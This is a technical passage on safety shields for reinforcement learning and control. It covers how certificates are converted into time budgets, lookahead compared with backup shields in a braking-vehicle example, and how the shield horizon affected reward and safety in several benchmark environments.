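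Some computations take longer than one step, so the system has to start them early enough to finish before their results are needed. Suppose a car's controller has a certificate, a proof that its current control law is safe, which is valid for another 19 milliseconds, but computing and verifying a new control law takes 20. A scheduler that only tests whether the certificate is valid now would not detect that it will expire before the new control law is ready.

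Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, solves this by converting a safety margin into a remaining time. If the margin $h$ shrinks no faster than $\alpha(h)$, the time until it reaches its lowest permitted value $h_{\min}$ is at least

$$\Phi = \int_{h_{\min}}^{h} \frac{ds}{\alpha(s)}.$$

For example, if the margin is 6 centimetres above its limit and shrinks by at most 2 metres per second, it stays above the limit for at least 30 milliseconds. The designer derives this formula in advance, so the scheduler doesn't have to simulate the car.

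Let $L$ be the longest time from the start of a computation to the handover, including communication and verification, and let $\Delta t$ be the interval at which the scheduler checks $\Phi$. The scheduler starts a new computation when $\Phi$ falls to $L + 2\Delta t$ and switches to a verified fallback if $\Phi$ falls to $\Delta t$. With $L=20$ and $\Delta t=5$ milliseconds, the threshold for starting a computation is 30 milliseconds. The next check comes less than 5 milliseconds after $\Phi$ reaches this threshold, so more than 25 milliseconds remain. The handover comes at most 20 milliseconds later, which leaves more than 5 milliseconds, enough to last until the next check.

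The proof requires the fallback to start instantly and to be safe in every state where the scheduler might need it. It also requires a firm value for $L$. The online shield for Snake has no upper bound on its computation time, so it would need a cut-off before this rule could apply. If the new control law arrives late or fails verification, the car remains safe, but the fallback may take over permanently.

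Malik reports that in a car-braking benchmark, evaluating the certificate this way took 60.5 times less computation than with a method that predicts the car's motion while it drives. This reduces the computation needed for scheduling but not for the new control law.

### Two shields that meet at the same horizon

Extra computing time allows a longer horizon. Under plain lookahead, this makes the agent safer because the shield blocks more actions as the horizon grows. If the shield uses a terminal safe set, the agent can instead take more actions and remains just as safe. A backup duration of zero, the limiting case that Kim and colleagues mention, leaves only the terminal set.

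The table shows both effects for the braking vehicle on a 100-unit road, where 606 states are safe and 20 of these are dead ends. It gives the number of states each shield accepts as the result of an action. The terminal safe set contains all safe states with a speed of at most 1.

| $H$ | Plain lookahead accepts | Dead ends among these | Backup shield accepts | Its top speed | Action sequences for plain lookahead | Steps on the backup path |
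|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 606 | 20 | 202 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 596 | 10 | 302 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 590 | 4 | 400 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 587 | 1 | 495 | 4 | 81 | 4 |
| 5 | 586 | 0 | 586 | 5 | 243 | 5 |
| 6 | 586 | 0 | 586 | 5 | 729 | 6 |

At $H=5$, both shields accept exactly the 586 states of the winning region, which plain lookahead approaches from above and the backup shield from below. Raising the horizon to 6 triples the number of sequences without changing the states either shield accepts. At $H=3$, plain lookahead wrongly accepts only 4 states, but those states lead to a crash. The backup shield rejects 186 harmless states, which slows the vehicle.

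A designer can also use this to test a horizon, by running both checks on the same actions and counting how often they disagree. An action that passes the backup check will still be allowed with a longer lookahead, and one that fails the plain check will still be blocked with a longer backup path. So if the model is exact, a longer horizon can change the decision only where the two checks disagree.

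### How the horizon affected a learning agent

In a random environment with estimated probabilities, a longer lookahead can reduce reward much more than a shorter one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published by Brorholt and colleagues in August 2026, tests horizons from 6 to 200 steps. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent gathers experience, the algorithm estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield for all states every 1,000 episodes. A longer horizon therefore adds computation to these updates rather than to each decision.

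The shield has two thresholds. Let $p_h(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable risk of a violation within $h$ steps after action $a$, calculated with the least favourable probabilities in the estimated ranges. The shield allows

$$\{a : p_h(s,a) \le \theta\} \quad\text{if this set isn't empty, and otherwise}\quad \{a : p_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} p_h(s,a') + \kappa\}.$$

By default, $\theta$ is 5% and $\kappa$ is 1%. If the available actions have risks of 3%, 4% and 20%, the shield allows the first two. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, the shield allows actions with risks up to 41%, so it is much stricter in dangerous states than the relative threshold with $\delta=0.5$.

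In 5% of training steps, the agent explores by choosing at random among all actions, including those the shield blocks. The shield may be blocking an action only because there is too little data about it, and the agent can get that data only by trying the action. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

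| Environment | States | Task and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep away from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator without slipping towards it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals among holes on slippery ground |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag the agent in |

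The horizon clearly affected safety in the last two. The table shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 training runs.

| $h$ | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
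| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent commits to 100 steps on one road. Most of the danger presumably lies near the end, because a constant risk that adds up to 40% over 100 steps would exceed 5% after 11 steps, and a shield with $h=25$ would have blocked the dangerous road. A designer who tried horizons of 6, 25, 50 and 75 would see no difference between them and might conclude that 6 was enough.

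In the gravity environment, each increase in the horizon makes the agent safer and reduces its reward. Part of this loss comes from the uncertain model, because assuming the least favourable probabilities at every step makes a long future look more dangerous than it is. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With estimated probability ranges and $h=100$, it was about as safe but earned only 8.27.

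In the other environments, the horizon has little or no effect on safety. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so all horizons from 25 upward give the same result. About 8% of those episodes were still unsafe, although the lookahead covered the whole episode and $\theta$ was 5%. In the aircraft environment, the shield mostly had to use its second threshold. Heck and colleagues show that even the first threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

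Recomputing the shield takes more computation than any other part of the method, but doing it more often didn't reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 4.5% to 9.7% in the antlion environment and fell from 3.9% to zero in the gravity environment. The reward fell sharply in both. Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

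### Choosing a horizon

Some of the quantities that determine a good horizon are available before the agent first acts, while others need measurements.

| Quantity | What it determines | Available beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | Shortest horizon at which a backup shield doesn't restrict speed | Yes, from the top speed and the brakes |
| Spacing of decisions | Shortest useful horizon if decisions are rare | Yes, on a fixed map |
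| Dead-end depth | Shortest horizon at which plain lookahead is exact | Sometimes, as an upper limit from the dynamics |
| Time budget | Longest horizon the shield can compute | The deadline is, but the designer has to measure the cost per step |
| Model error | Longest horizon with reliable risk estimates | No, it takes data |

A designer can use them as follows:

1. Look for a terminal safe set and a backup policy that reaches it. If they exist, set $H$ to the longest time the policy needs, plus one step for the action under test. A shorter horizon makes the agent slower but not less safe.
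2. Otherwise, look for an upper limit $D$ on the depth of dead ends and use $H=D+1$, which makes plain lookahead exact.
3. If the agent decides only at certain points, choose a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring ones.
4. Work out the longest horizon that fits the time budget in the worst case, not on average.
5. If the shield relies on estimated risks, work out how far ahead the model is accurate enough.
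6. If the horizon from the first three steps is longer than either limit, change the system or the type of check.

The fourth step often determines the choice of horizon. If the shield has 100 milliseconds and each simulated step takes 10 microseconds, it can simulate 10,000 steps. This allows $H=3$ for an exhaustive search with 18 actions, $H=8$ with 3 actions, and $H=10{,}000$ for a single backup path. With 18 actions, $H=4$ takes 111,150 simulated steps, so even a computer ten times as fast could not finish the search in time.

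The error in the estimated risk can grow almost in proportion to the horizon. If the model's probabilities are off by up to 0.5% per step and the designer tolerates an error of 5% in the estimated risk, the horizon should be about 10 at most. A backup shield that accounts for a firm error limit at every step doesn't need this cap.

If nobody can derive a limit on the dead-end depth, testing is the only way to choose the horizon. Giacobbe and colleagues compared how much computation each bound required with the properties that the shield first satisfied at that bound. They report that 3 steps were enough to satisfy the simple properties. Tests can prove that a horizon is too short. If the shield allows an action and then no action passes in the next state, that state is a dead end of depth $H$, so an exact lookahead needs at least $H+1$. But a test without such failures may have missed deeper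 dead ends.

When the limits conflict, slowing the agent down can help more than using a faster computer. Suppose the braking vehicle's shield can simulate only 100 steps per decision. An exhaustive search takes 39 steps with $H=3$ and 120 with $H=4$, so the shield can't reach the required horizon of 5. If the designer lowers the top speed from 5 to 3, the deepest dead end has depth 2, and $H=3$ is enough. The backup shield with $H=3$ imposes the same speed limit without changing the vehicle, and its check takes three simulated steps.
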